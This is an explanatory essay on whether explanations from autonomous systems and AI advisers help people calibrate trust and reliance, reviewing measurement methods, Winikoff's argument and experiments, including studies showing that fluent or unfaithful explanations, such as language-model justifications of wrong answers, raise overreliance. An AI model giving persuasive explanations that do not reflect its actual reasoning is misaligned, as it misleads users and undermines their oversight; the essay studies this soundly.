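# Do explanations help people trust and oversee autonomous systems?

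## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each step. Robots, automated vehicles and AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer) are examples. Some cars can drive themselves on a motorway, staying in their lane, keeping their distance and braking for slower traffic, while the driver decides from minute to minute whether to leave the car in control. The driver can err by leaving the car in control on a stretch of road it cannot handle, or by taking over when it was about to do the right thing.

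The computer scientist Michael Winikoff, among others, has argued that people need explanations from autonomous systems to trust them to the right degree. To test that argument, researchers have to distinguish several things that people commonly call "trust". An explanation may make a driver feel better about an autonomous car, change when the driver takes over, or improve the driver's understanding of how the car works, and it may do any one of these without the others.

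### Trust and reliance

Most researchers follow *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) in defining trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable, meaning they have something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. By this definition, someone watching a film of a self-driving car may have views about the car but hardly trusts it, because they have nothing at stake.

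Reliance means following a system's advice or leaving it to act. Lee and See borrowed from social psychology a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so one can occur without the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller and fully intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) pointed out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 papers on reliance, that people also sometimes rely on a system they do not much trust because they have to.

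More trust is not always better, because people can trust automation too much as well as too little. Lee and See gave examples of both. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 did not intervene even as it crashed the aircraft. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, where more trust might have helped, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

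Designers should aim for calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what the system can do. Too much trust, or overtrust, can lead people to misuse a system, and too little can lead them not to use a good one. Sanneman and Shah (2020) made this point in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, objecting that researchers in their field often give higher trust as the reason for building explainable robots.

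Trust should match a system's performance in each situation, not just on average. Sanneman and Shah imagined a vehicle trained on plenty of highway data and very little city data. A driver whose trust matches the vehicle's average performance will trust it too little on the highway and too much in the city. Lee and See argued that trust should have specificity, meaning that it follows a system's separate functions and its changes over time. They also argued for resolution, meaning that when a system gets much better or worse, trust should change a lot too.

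For single decisions, overreliance means relying on the system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Understanding is a separate matter. A person understands a system to the extent that they can explain how it works and predict what it will do, and someone who understands a system very well may refuse to rely on it because of what they know.

### Explanations, confidence and black boxes

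An explanation is an account of why a system did or recommended something. It may come from the system, a separate tool or an investigator. After a car brakes hard, a dashboard message might read "pedestrian on the right", which explains a single action. The owner's manual might state that the car steers by painted lane markings, which explains how the system works in general. A display that reads "70 per cent certain" states confidence but gives no reason. Researchers who study transparency often test such statements alongside explanations.

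Confidence figures and explanations affect trust calibration differently. According to Lee and See, people base their trust on a system's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). A confidence figure bears directly on performance, while an explanation usually describes process. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a review of 96 papers on trust calibration, notes that users then have to work out for themselves what that process implies about performance. For example, a driver who knows that the car steers by lane markings still has to infer that it may do badly on a road with worn paint, and not every driver will.

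Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) warned in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* that the confidence figures from machine-learning systems do not always match how often those systems are right. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the behaviour, but an unfaithful explanation can still be convincing.

The phrase "black box" has two nearly opposite meanings in this field. In machine learning, it means a model whose workings people cannot see or follow, such as a large neural network. In aviation, and now in robotics, it means a device or program that records what a system sensed, decided and did, so that investigators can look at the data afterwards. One car can contain both, with a recorder logging the decisions of a neural network.

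### One hundred decisions

A hypothetical example shows how far reliance and calibration can diverge. Suppose a system gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 80. Without explanations, a user relies on it in 78 of the 80 right cases and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. An added explanation might be persuasive, meaning that it is fluent and reassuring whether or not the advice is sound. Or it might be discriminating, meaning that it makes bad advice look bad but also raises some doubt about good advice.

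| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Discriminating explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies when the system is right (80 cases) | 78 | 80 | 76 |
| Relies when the system is wrong (20 cases) | 12 | 18 | 4 |
| Total reliance | 90 | 98 | 80 |
| Overreliance | 60% | 90% | 20% |
| Underreliance | 2.5% | 0% | 5% |
| Appropriate decisions | 86 | 82 | 92 |

A decision is appropriate here if the user accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. Mehrotra and colleagues found this way of counting in several studies. A researcher who measured only reliance would call the persuasive explanation a success, because it raises the number of accepted recommendations from 90 to 98. But it also raises overreliance from 60 to 90 per cent, and the user makes four fewer appropriate decisions. Accepting all the advice without reading it would produce 80 appropriate decisions. The user's own judgement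 added six to that number before the persuasive explanation and adds only two with it.

The discriminating explanation lowers reliance by ten cases and gives the best score. The user accepts eight fewer pieces of bad advice but rejects four pieces of good advice instead of two. The explanation therefore reduces total harm as long as a wrongful rejection does less than four times the harm of a wrongful acceptance.

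With the discriminating explanation, total reliance also happens to equal the system's accuracy, 80 in 100. This match alone is little evidence that users judge individual cases well. A user who relied on the system in 80 cases picked at random would, on average, accept 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. That user would make only 68 appropriate decisions, compared with 80 for someone who accepted every answer.

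### Asking people how much they trust

Researchers most often measure trust with a questionnaire. The one they use most, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), has 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system", which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the questionnaire, which was written for automation in general, also works for AI. In the study, 1,485 people watched short videos of automated vehicles and chatbots that performed well or badly. The good vehicle drove through a city without a fault, and the bad one approached a crosswalk, seemingly without slowing for a pedestrian. Average trust was 4.1 for the good vehicle and 2.1 for the bad one, and average distrust was 2.9 and 5.0. The questionnaire can therefore detect a large difference in quality.

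Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because the two correlated at about -0.95 in their data. Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of only -0.70 and advised researchers to report two separate scores. A single average cannot show whether a middling score comes from distrust or from not knowing the system. They acknowledged that wording might partly explain why trust and distrust separated, since the distrust items are also the negatively worded ones.

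McGrath and colleagues have since produced a three-item version. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for the use of generative AI, reports that scores on this version predict people's intention to rely on a system. It adds that a high or low trust score cannot by itself show good judgement.

A trust score of 4.1 out of 7 can't be converted into a number of miles between failures, so it is hard to tell whether trust matches reliability. Wischnewski and colleagues found two ways in which researchers had tried to get around this problem. Most compared groups, and considered trust calibrated if people who used a more reliable system reported more trust than people who used a less reliable one. This only shows that people can tell the systems apart, and both groups may still trust far too much. Other researchers varied the reliability and calculated how closely trust followed it.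 This is closer to the definition, but a person who overreacts to every change in reliability can still produce a strong correlation.

Wischnewski and colleagues excluded a common study design from their review. In these studies, experimenters ask people how much they trust a system with and without an explanation, but don't measure what the system can do, so nobody can tell whether any extra trust was deserved.

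### Watching what they do

Behaviour is easier to compare with reliability because researchers can count reliance and correctness together, as in the 100 cases. Eighteen of the 96 papers in the CHI review made this kind of comparison. In one experiment, people searched images for dangerous vehicles and earned credit for speed and accuracy. They could check each image by hand or delegate it to an automated aid. The experimenters knew how reliable the aid was, so they could calculate the ideal number of images to delegate. Delegating 18 images counted as overtrust, and delegating only 10 counted as undertrust.

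Many behavioural measures are cruder than this. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither figure shows whether the AI's answer was right. Sixteen papers reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, which is better but doesn't distinguish accepting wrong answers from rejecting right ones. In the example above, a user who rejected all 20 wrong answers and 18 of the right ones would score 82, the same as the user with the persuasive explanation, despite trusting the AI too little rather than too much.

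Agreement can also be a coincidence, since a user who accepts a correct answer may have been about to give it anyway. To deal with this, Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people should answer first, then see the advice, then have a chance to revise. Researchers can then measure how often people who started out wrong switch to the system's correct answer, and how often people who started out right keep their answer when the system is wrong. Of the 22 papers Raees and Papangelis reviewed, about ten used these measures, and 20 had people answer in two or more steps.

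The procedure suits advice much better than autonomous systems, because people in a self-driving car don't steer round a bend themselves and then check what the car would have done. Wischnewski and colleagues distinguished cooperation, where a person can accept or reject each output, from delegation, where a person accepts or rejects the system as a whole. With delegation, they wrote, researchers can observe at most when people take over. The most fine-grained measures of calibration therefore come from work on advice, and applying the results to cars and robots requires some caution.

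Behaviour alone does not show whether a person trusts a machine, because they may leave a task to it simply to save effort. For this reason, Scharowski and colleagues argued that a study that measures only reliance does not measure trust. Sanneman and Shah recommended using a trust scale together with a measure of behaviour, as did Wischnewski and colleagues. Only about a fifth of the 65 papers reviewed by Mehrotra and colleagues combined the two.

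Low stakes also weaken both methods. Of the user studies that Mehrotra and colleagues examined, 78 per cent had some element of risk, but this mostly involved points in a simulation or a bonus for good performance. Only one used an inherently dangerous task, dismantling traction batteries. If trust requires having something to lose, some of these experiments may have involved little trust. The CHI review found no field studies.

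Wischnewski and colleagues suggest that, without help, people generally trust reliable systems more than unreliable ones, though in some experiments they trusted poor systems too much and good ones too little. People also react unevenly to changes in reliability. In one experiment, those who saw a system fall from perfect to 80 per cent reliability judged it less reliable than those who had known it at 80 per cent throughout. Some explanations improved calibration, and others made no difference.

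### Asking them to predict the system

Understanding has to be tested separately, usually by asking people to predict the system's behavior. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts what the system will do. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the system's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts what the system would do if the input were different. For example, a person who is shown why a car braked for a cyclist in daylight might be asked whether it would have braked at dusk.

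Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, worked out how to run such tests fairly. In their forward test, students studied 16 examples of a model's decisions and predicted its decisions on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. The change in their score measured the effect of the explanations. Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the test cases, because many explanations reveal the model's decision. They also balanced cases the model got right with cases it got wrong. Otherwise, a student who knew the subject but nothing about the model could have predicted an accurate model's decisions most of the time.

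Few of the five explanation methods tested brought a clear gain. The largest gain, about 11 percentage points, came from one method on data about people's incomes. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them in the counterfactual test. Researchers still use these tests, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the counterfactual version to explanations that language models write about their own answers.

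People can predict a system's decisions accurately and still misunderstand how it makes them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people learn how a simulated AI sorted line graphs into two classes. The explanation was highlighting on each graph, which was fully correct for one group and partly wrong for others. Participants completed 20 rounds with feedback and then 20 without, and their scores on the second 20 were the measure of understanding. Some predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' ratings of their own understanding tracked their scores only in the group that saw fully correct highlighting.

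According to *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020), prediction tests also do not establish that a person trusts the system, and they cover one case at a time, so they miss anything that single cases do not show. A person might correctly predict every turn and stop of an automated car without knowing what its manufacturer does with the camera footage.

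## The argument that people need explanations to trust a machine appropriately

In a 2017 article for The Conversation, Michael Winikoff argued that building autonomous systems that work well is not enough to make people trust them. He proposed three further prerequisites: a system should be able to explain its decisions, people it harms should have some way to get compensation, and its decisions should take account of human values where these are at stake.

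The article's example is software that coordinates disaster relief by giving each rescuer a task and a location. Some of its orders may seem odd to the rescuer who receives them even though they are right for the operation as a whole. Suppose it sends a crew past a collapsed apartment block to a school two miles further on, because a second crew with cutting gear will reach the block within minutes. The first crew doesn't know about the second, so the order looks like a mistake. Winikoff thought rescuers would be unlikely to trust such orders without an explanation.

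Recourse matters because every system will sometimes fail, and people still need to be able to trust it. Winikoff suggested an insurance scheme modelled on New Zealand's accident compensation, since lawsuits could set individuals against multinational companies. If trust requires having something to lose, as Lee and See held, then a promise of compensation reduces how much trust people need. It doesn't help them judge how much trust the system deserves, which is what an explanation is meant to do.

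Winikoff illustrated why values matter with a system that looks after a person with dementia who wants to go for a walk but would not be safe alone. The system could let them go, stop them or tell a relative, and it has to weigh safety, independence and privacy to choose well. When writing for researchers, Winikoff made formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified) the third prerequisite rather than values, and treated human values as a support for the others.

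Winikoff called the prerequisites "educated guesses" because nobody had run the experiments to test them. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* (2024), Winikoff still held that explanation supports appropriate trust, and proposed a way to explain systems made of several components.

### The argument in four premises

Many researchers have assumed that explanations raise trust. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, named this assumption the explainability-trust hypothesis and quoted a dozen published statements of it. Winikoff's claim is about appropriate trust, so it predicts that explanations will raise trust in a good system and lower it in a bad one. The part of the argument that concerns explanation has four premises:

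1. People see only some of what a system does, so they cannot tell from its behaviour alone how far to trust it.
2. An explanation reveals the process behind the behaviour.
3. People can judge whether that process is a good one.
4. People adjust their trust to match that judgement.

If all four are true, explanations will bring people's trust closer to what a system deserves. To conclude that people *need* explanations, Winikoff also has to show that nothing else would do this equally well.

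How much people see of a system's behaviour depends on the system and on their situation. Someone who rides to work in the same automated car every day sees most of what matters for that commute. Andras, Esterle and colleagues, in *Trusting Intelligent Machines*, thought that such a person was unlikely to keep asking for explanations. If everyone were in that position, watching would be enough, and the premise that people see too little would be false. The rescuer sees far less, and the crew may never learn whether the odd order was right, even after the operation ends.

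An unfaithful explanation does not reveal the process behind a decision. Many explanation tools fit a second, simpler model to the outputs of a neural network and then describe the simpler model, which may work differently. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) retells an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a tool gave almost the same explanation for labelling a picture of a dog "husky" as for labelling it "flute". Winikoff set aside systems that learn and change over time, and had in mind programs that choose their actions by consulting explicit goals, beliefs and plans. These programs are easier to explain faithfully because they can report which goals, beliefs and plans they used.

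Even a faithful explanation is no use to someone who cannot judge it. According to *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a system gains trust through its reasoning only if the person understands how it really reasons and finds that this matches their own idea of good reasoning. A small decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, is easy to follow, but a layperson who doesn't know how a diagnosis should go cannot tell a good medical one from a bad one. Knowing the subject is not enough either. Kästner and colleagues imagined a cancer-detection system that its engineer has good reason to trust, while the engineer's friend, an oncologist, knows the disease but has no insight into the system.

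Some processes may be too hard for anyone to judge. Andras and colleagues point to the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which won with moves that expert players could not explain. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge, and concludes that the search can fail even with complete knowledge, perfect communication and aligned incentives. The rescue example is easier because rescuers know about roads, injuries and equipment, so they can judge a reason such as "a crew with cutting gear is four minutes away from the block".

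The last premise, that people adjust their trust to match their judgement, can fail in several ways. Kästner and colleagues note that an explanation cannot raise trust that is already at its maximum, and that it may lower trust by exposing a fault. For Winikoff's argument, however, lowering trust in a faulty system would be a success. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments, also includes showing people when not to trust a system among the uses of explanation. A study in which explanations reduced trust is therefore evidence against the explainability-trust hypothesis, but not necessarily against Winikoff's argument.

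Drivers can misjudge how far to trust a satellite navigation system when it takes an unusual route. Andras and colleagues suggest that a few such surprises can outweigh a long run of normal behaviour in the driver's mind, and that an explanation, such as an accident on the usual road, lets the driver disregard them. The driver's trust is then well calibrated if there really was an accident, but a false explanation would lead the driver to ignore a real sign of a fault.

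Philosophers have also asked whether one person can trust a system and examine its explanations at the same time. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* presents the two attitudes as incompatible, because using an explanation well means questioning the system and trusting it means setting such questions aside. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, also connect trust with not monitoring, but they defend the claim that explainability fosters trust. The conflict seems less serious if the two attitudes can come one after the other. A rescuer might examine the first 20 orders closely, find the reasons sound and then stop checking, although this becomes risky if the software or the disaster changes.

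Kästner and colleagues make the argument without the premise about adjusting trust. They call a system trustworthy to a person in some context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing that it does. An accurate explanation can justify that belief regardless of how the person then feels. Whether a belief would be justified is a philosophical question, so experiments on people's trust can't refute the argument in this form. But the argument in this form also gives no reason to expect that people will rely on systems more wisely.

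### Trust without explanations

Whether people need explanations depends on what other evidence they could use to judge how far to trust a system. In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) argued that explainability is necessary only for kinds of trust that are inappropriate for AI anyway. On Baron's view, people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have sound evidence of how it behaves. The philosopher Ning Fan replied that such systems cannot be objects of trust because they are opaque. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) found Baron's case stronger than Fan had allowed.

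The most familiar evidence of this kind is a track record. People trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses without following each one, and they can trust a machine in the same way. But one person's experience is weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose a passenger has taken 300 trips in a self-driving car without a failure. If the failure rate were 1 in 100, the chance of 300 trips without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the passenger can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1 in 100. A manufacturer with 10,000 such cars, each with 300 trips, has data on 3 million trips. If none of them failed, it can conclude with the same confidence that the rate is below about 1 in a million.

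Those figures are a guide to future trips only if those trips resemble past ones. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* adds that the recorded outcomes must be correct and must measure what people care about. Andras and colleagues argue that a new machine has no record, so its first users need an explanation of how it works. Rescue software might never build up a useful record, because major disasters are rare and differ from one another.

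Formal verification can cover situations that tests have missed. Winikoff gave the example of a guarantee that a car will never accelerate when it has detected another car directly ahead. Passengers would benefit from this guarantee without understanding anything about the car. But if the camera misses the vehicle ahead, the car can accelerate into it without breaking the guarantee. A proof also covers only the properties that somebody thought to specify. Proving that the rescue software never gives one crew two jobs at once would not show that it sends the right crew to the right place.

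With certification, experts test the system and everyone else relies on the experts. Afroogh and colleagues prefer this approach and compare it to medicine, where patients have safely taken acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades although scientists do not fully understand how it works. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* points out that the user then has to decide whether the experts deserve trust. Afroogh and colleagues also warn that expert panels may be biased, slow down deployment or fall under the control of powerful interests.

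People can also assume that a certificate guarantees more than it does. Andras and colleagues mention the padlock that browsers show beside a web address, which leads users to trust the site. The padlock means that the connection is encrypted, but a fraudulent shop can have one too. A certificate also doesn't distinguish between individual decisions, so it would give a rescuer the same reason to follow every order the software issued, including the bad ones.

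*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* describes a classifier that is right only half the time but whose errors follow a pattern. It might be right in 90 per cent of one group of cases and 10 per cent of another group of the same size. An explanation that revealed the pattern would let a user trust the classifier in the first group and doubt it in the second. Accurate confidence figures that varied from case to case could do the same without an explanation.

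But a confidence figure gives people no way to add information that the system lacks. Suppose the rescue software is 90 per cent confident in sending a crew to the school, and a rescuer has just seen the bridge on the way there collapse. If the software's explanation includes the route, the rescuer can tell at once that the order is based on old information. With only the figure, they would have to guess whether the software had already accounted for the collapse. The argument that explanations are necessary is strongest in cases like this, where people must judge single decisions and may have information the system lacks. Calling explanations a "prerequisite" seems too strong for a daily commute in a car with a long safety record.

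### Explanation as a sign of competence

*Beyond Explainable AI*, a position paper by nearly 50 researchers, lists five false assumptions behind explainable AI, including that explanations can calibrate trust. Afroogh and colleagues argue that people often treat the mere presence of an explanation as evidence that the system is competent, without weighing what the explanation contains. People then trust the system more whether it is right or wrong. This would defeat Winikoff's argument even if the explanation were faithful and the person were able to judge it well, because the person doesn't try to judge it.

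In support, Afroogh and colleagues quote a statement from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) that people interpret explanations as "a general signal of competence". The statement describes earlier research, not a result of the paper's own experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people would rather form a general impression of the AI than make the effort to evaluate every explanation. Afroogh and colleagues also cite a study in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. This is more direct evidence, since it suggests that the content made little difference. However, it does not establish that people would follow wrong advice equally often.

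The paper also makes a logical argument against explaining one model with another. If the second model matches the first completely and people can understand it, the first was never a black box. If it does not match completely, the explanation is unfaithful or incomplete, and the match itself needs explaining. This argument is less convincing, because an incomplete explanation can still be accurate about what a person needs to know. A mechanic can correctly tell a driver that worn pads made the brakes squeal without describing the whole car. Afroogh and colleagues also criticize only explanations produced after the fact for complex models such as neural networks. The logical argument does not apply to a planning program that reports its own goals and beliefs, although its users might still take its reports as a sign of competence.

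The best reply is that the objection applies to passive explanations, which people can only read, but not to explanations they can check or question. Winikoff had already suggested that explanations might take the form of a conversation. If the rescue software explains an order as "optimised across all sectors", the crew can only accept or reject the order. If it explains that a second crew is four minutes from the apartment block, they can check this by radio. They could also ask why the second crew isn't going to the school instead. Bad orders would then often come with reasons that turn out to be false or answers that make no sense.

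Some support for this reply comes from *Beyond Explainable AI* itself, which describes the psychologist Robert Hoffman's review of 34 explainable systems. The review found that interactive explanations improved people's understanding the most but were used the least. Afroogh and colleagues also write that real calibration of trust requires safeguards, such as making users consider why a recommendation might be wrong.

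Researchers call such safeguards cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues found that three of them reduced overreliance without eliminating it, though people disliked the designs that worked best. These results support the reply only indirectly, because none of the designs let people question the explanation. They only changed when people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation, or let people choose whether to see them. Forcing people to think can also be too demanding. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people had to read a conversation and a document and then write a correct response. Forcing functions did not bring the hoped-for benefit, and users complained about the effort of writing their own response first.

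Afroogh and colleagues doubt that interaction can fix the problems with explanations of black-box models. They argue that it may add more layers of interpretation, and that experts who approve an unfaithful explanation only produce "expert-endorsed misinformation". This is a good objection if the aim is to understand the system, but a weaker one if the aim is to decide whether to follow one order. Suppose the crew confirms that another team is about to reach the apartment block. They then have a good reason to drive on to the school, even if the software chose it for another reason, although they still won't know what the software will do next time.

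### Where the predictions differ

If people who were given explanations reported more trust in a reliable system, Winikoff's view and that of Afroogh and colleagues could both explain the result. To tell the two views apart, experimenters have to vary the quality of the advice or the content of the explanations.

| Experiment | If people judge the content | If they see a sign of competence |
|---|---|---|
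| Add explanations to advice that is sometimes wrong | Reliance falls mainly where the advice is wrong | Reliance rises on right and wrong advice alike |
| Replace real explanations with fluent, empty ones | Reliance falls | Reliance stays about the same |
| Make the system worse without telling users | Trust falls further with explanations than without | Explanations keep trust high |

The last of these experiments adapts a test from *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, which counts trust as warranted only if it could change when the system's quality changes. If people trust a system because its screen is well designed, their trust would stay the same after the system got worse. The same is true if they trust it because its explanations are fluent, as long as the explanations stay fluent.

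Those who defend explanations that people can check can accept that passive explanations will produce the results in the right-hand column. But they expect people who can check or question the reasons to reject more wrong advice while still accepting most of the correct advice. If Afroogh and colleagues are right, questioning will add little when the explanations are unfaithful, and people will do at least as well with an expert-verified system that gives no explanations.

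## Experiments with explained AI advice

Most of the evidence on how explanations affect reliance comes from experiments on advice, in which an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. In the standard design, some participants decide alone, some see the AI's answer, and some see the answer with an explanation. In many studies, each participant answers alone and then again after seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, with the person as the judge.

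The researchers know the correct answers and make sure the AI is wrong in some cases. They need these cases to test calibration, because if the AI were always right, an explanation that persuaded people to accept everything would look perfect.

Good models rarely make errors, so researchers usually choose cases that include more of them. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, used a model that was right in 84 per cent of ordinary cases, but they included so many hard cases that it was right in only 75 per cent of the cases participants saw. Participants in these experiments therefore see more errors than most users would, which should, if anything, make them more suspicious.

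The accuracy of people's final decisions can be misleading. In a yes-or-no task where the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, an explanation changes accuracy by

*p* × (rise in acceptance of right advice) − (1 − *p*) × (rise in acceptance of wrong advice).

Explanations can raise accuracy without making people better at spotting the AI's errors. If the AI is right in 75 per cent of cases and an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong, accuracy rises by 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 points. Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern in an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, where the AI was right 87 per cent of the time and unaided people 51 per cent. Explanations improved people's decisions but also made them accept more of the AI's wrong answers.

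### Early results

Zhang and colleagues asked 72 people to predict whether a person in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about the person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and made a prediction. They then saw some information about the AI and chose between their own prediction and the AI's. Participants who saw the AI's confidence switched to its prediction more often when that confidence was above 80 per cent, while those who didn't see it switched about equally often at every level.

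Nine other people instead saw an explanation, a bar chart of how far each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. They switched about as often when the AI was nearly guessing as when it was nearly certain. Nine people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but Zhang and colleagues suggested a plausible reason for the failure. When the AI predicted a high income, the main reason given was often marital status, which looks sensible however confident the AI is. When the AI was nearly guessing, the bars almost cancelled out, but people without training in machine learning would probably not think to add them up.

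Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well, so that following the AI blindly would not raise accuracy. Explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, even when humans had written the explanations. Afroogh and colleagues would expect this result if people take an explanation as a sign of competence.

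Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions, such as making people wait for the AI's explanation, and found that they reduced overreliance. But Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people also accepted less of the correct advice. If acceptance of right and wrong advice fell by the same amount, accuracy would fall whenever the AI was right more than half the time. Cognitive forcing functions are therefore most useful when the AI is often wrong, or when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

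Zhang and colleagues had all participants answer before seeing the AI's advice, so even those who got no explanation had to think first. Experiments designed this way may find less overreliance than occurs in ordinary use, where people often see the AI's answer first.

### When an explanation is worth checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people often overrely on AI because checking its answers is not worth the effort. Someone who receives an answer with an explanation can accept the answer without reading the explanation, use the explanation to check the answer, or do the task alone. The explanations in two experiments saved people little work. In one of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, people answered questions about a passage of text, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which used photographs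 of meals, checking the AI's estimate for each ingredient was about as hard as judging the whole meal.

The argument can be put in terms of costs. Let *q* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong answer, *c* the effort of checking the explanation, *d* the share of errors that a check exposes, and *t* the effort of doing the task alone. To keep things simple, assume that a check never raises a false alarm and that people who do the task alone always get it right. The average cost of each choice is then:

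- accept the answer unread: *qL*
- check the explanation: *c* + (1 − *d*)*qL*
- do the task alone: *t*

Suppose a wrong answer costs £10, the AI is wrong in one case in five, and checking catches three-quarters of its errors. Accepting every answer unchecked costs an average of £2 per case. Checking reduces that to 50p, plus the effort of checking. If doing the task alone takes £3 worth of effort and produces no errors, checking is the best choice as long as it takes less than £1.50 worth. If doing the task alone takes only £1.20 worth, checking has to take less than 70p worth, because the errors it misses still cost 50p per case.

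To calibrate reliance, an explanation therefore has to look different when the AI is wrong, and checking it has to take clearly less effort than redoing the task. If it looks the same whether the AI is right or wrong, *d* is zero and reading even a short explanation wastes time. Fok and Weld (2024) similarly argued that explanations help when people can use them to verify the answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested how effort affects overreliance, which is accepting an AI's wrong answers. In five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. Explanations reduced overreliance in harder mazes, which took more effort to solve alone. Overreliance fell further when the explanations were easier to follow, and also fell when correct answers earned more money. In the last study,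 people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

Mazes suit this theory unusually well because anyone can follow a suggested route and see whether it hits a wall. Someone who reads a recommendation about a medical scan or a loan may have no such way to check it.

The stakes in most experiments also give people little reason to check. Zhang and colleagues paid 5 cents for a correct answer and took away 2 cents for a wrong one. With an AI that was wrong a quarter of the time, accepting every answer without checking earned people, on average, less than 2 cents a case less than getting every case right. People might check more carefully if a mistake could hurt someone. But the same arithmetic implies that they will check less as systems improve. If the AI in the £10 example were wrong only once in 50 cases, checking would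 save at most 15p a case, so it would make sense to skip a check that took even a little effort.

### Fluent explanations from language models

A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any answer, so its explanations may look much the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each participant answered eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with the help of an invented AI called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Every participant saw responses with an explanation, with three links to sources, with both and with neither.

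| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| People agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Average accuracy of final answers | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Explanations on their own raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Agreement with right answers rose more, perhaps because people already accepted most of the wrong ones, so accuracy went up a little. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, which is why participants agreed with Theta's answers without explanations more often when they were wrong. Even with explanations, people scored slightly below the 50 per cent they would have got by accepting every answer.

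Participants also rated justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for right answers, at about 5.5 out of 7. Explanations made them more confident and less inclined to ask a follow-up question.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Their 301 participants read answers and explanations from one of three language models and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 per cent and perfect judgement 100 per cent. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored 59 or 60 per cent. The models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, scored between 75 and 78 per cent, so they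 contained information about likely errors that the explanations left out.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no more discerning. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations, short ones, and single sentences such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". For one model, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. People scored 54 per cent with the long explanations and 57 per cent with the single sentences, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This seems inconsistent with the idea that people judge explanations by their content, because the long ones gave them far more to judge.

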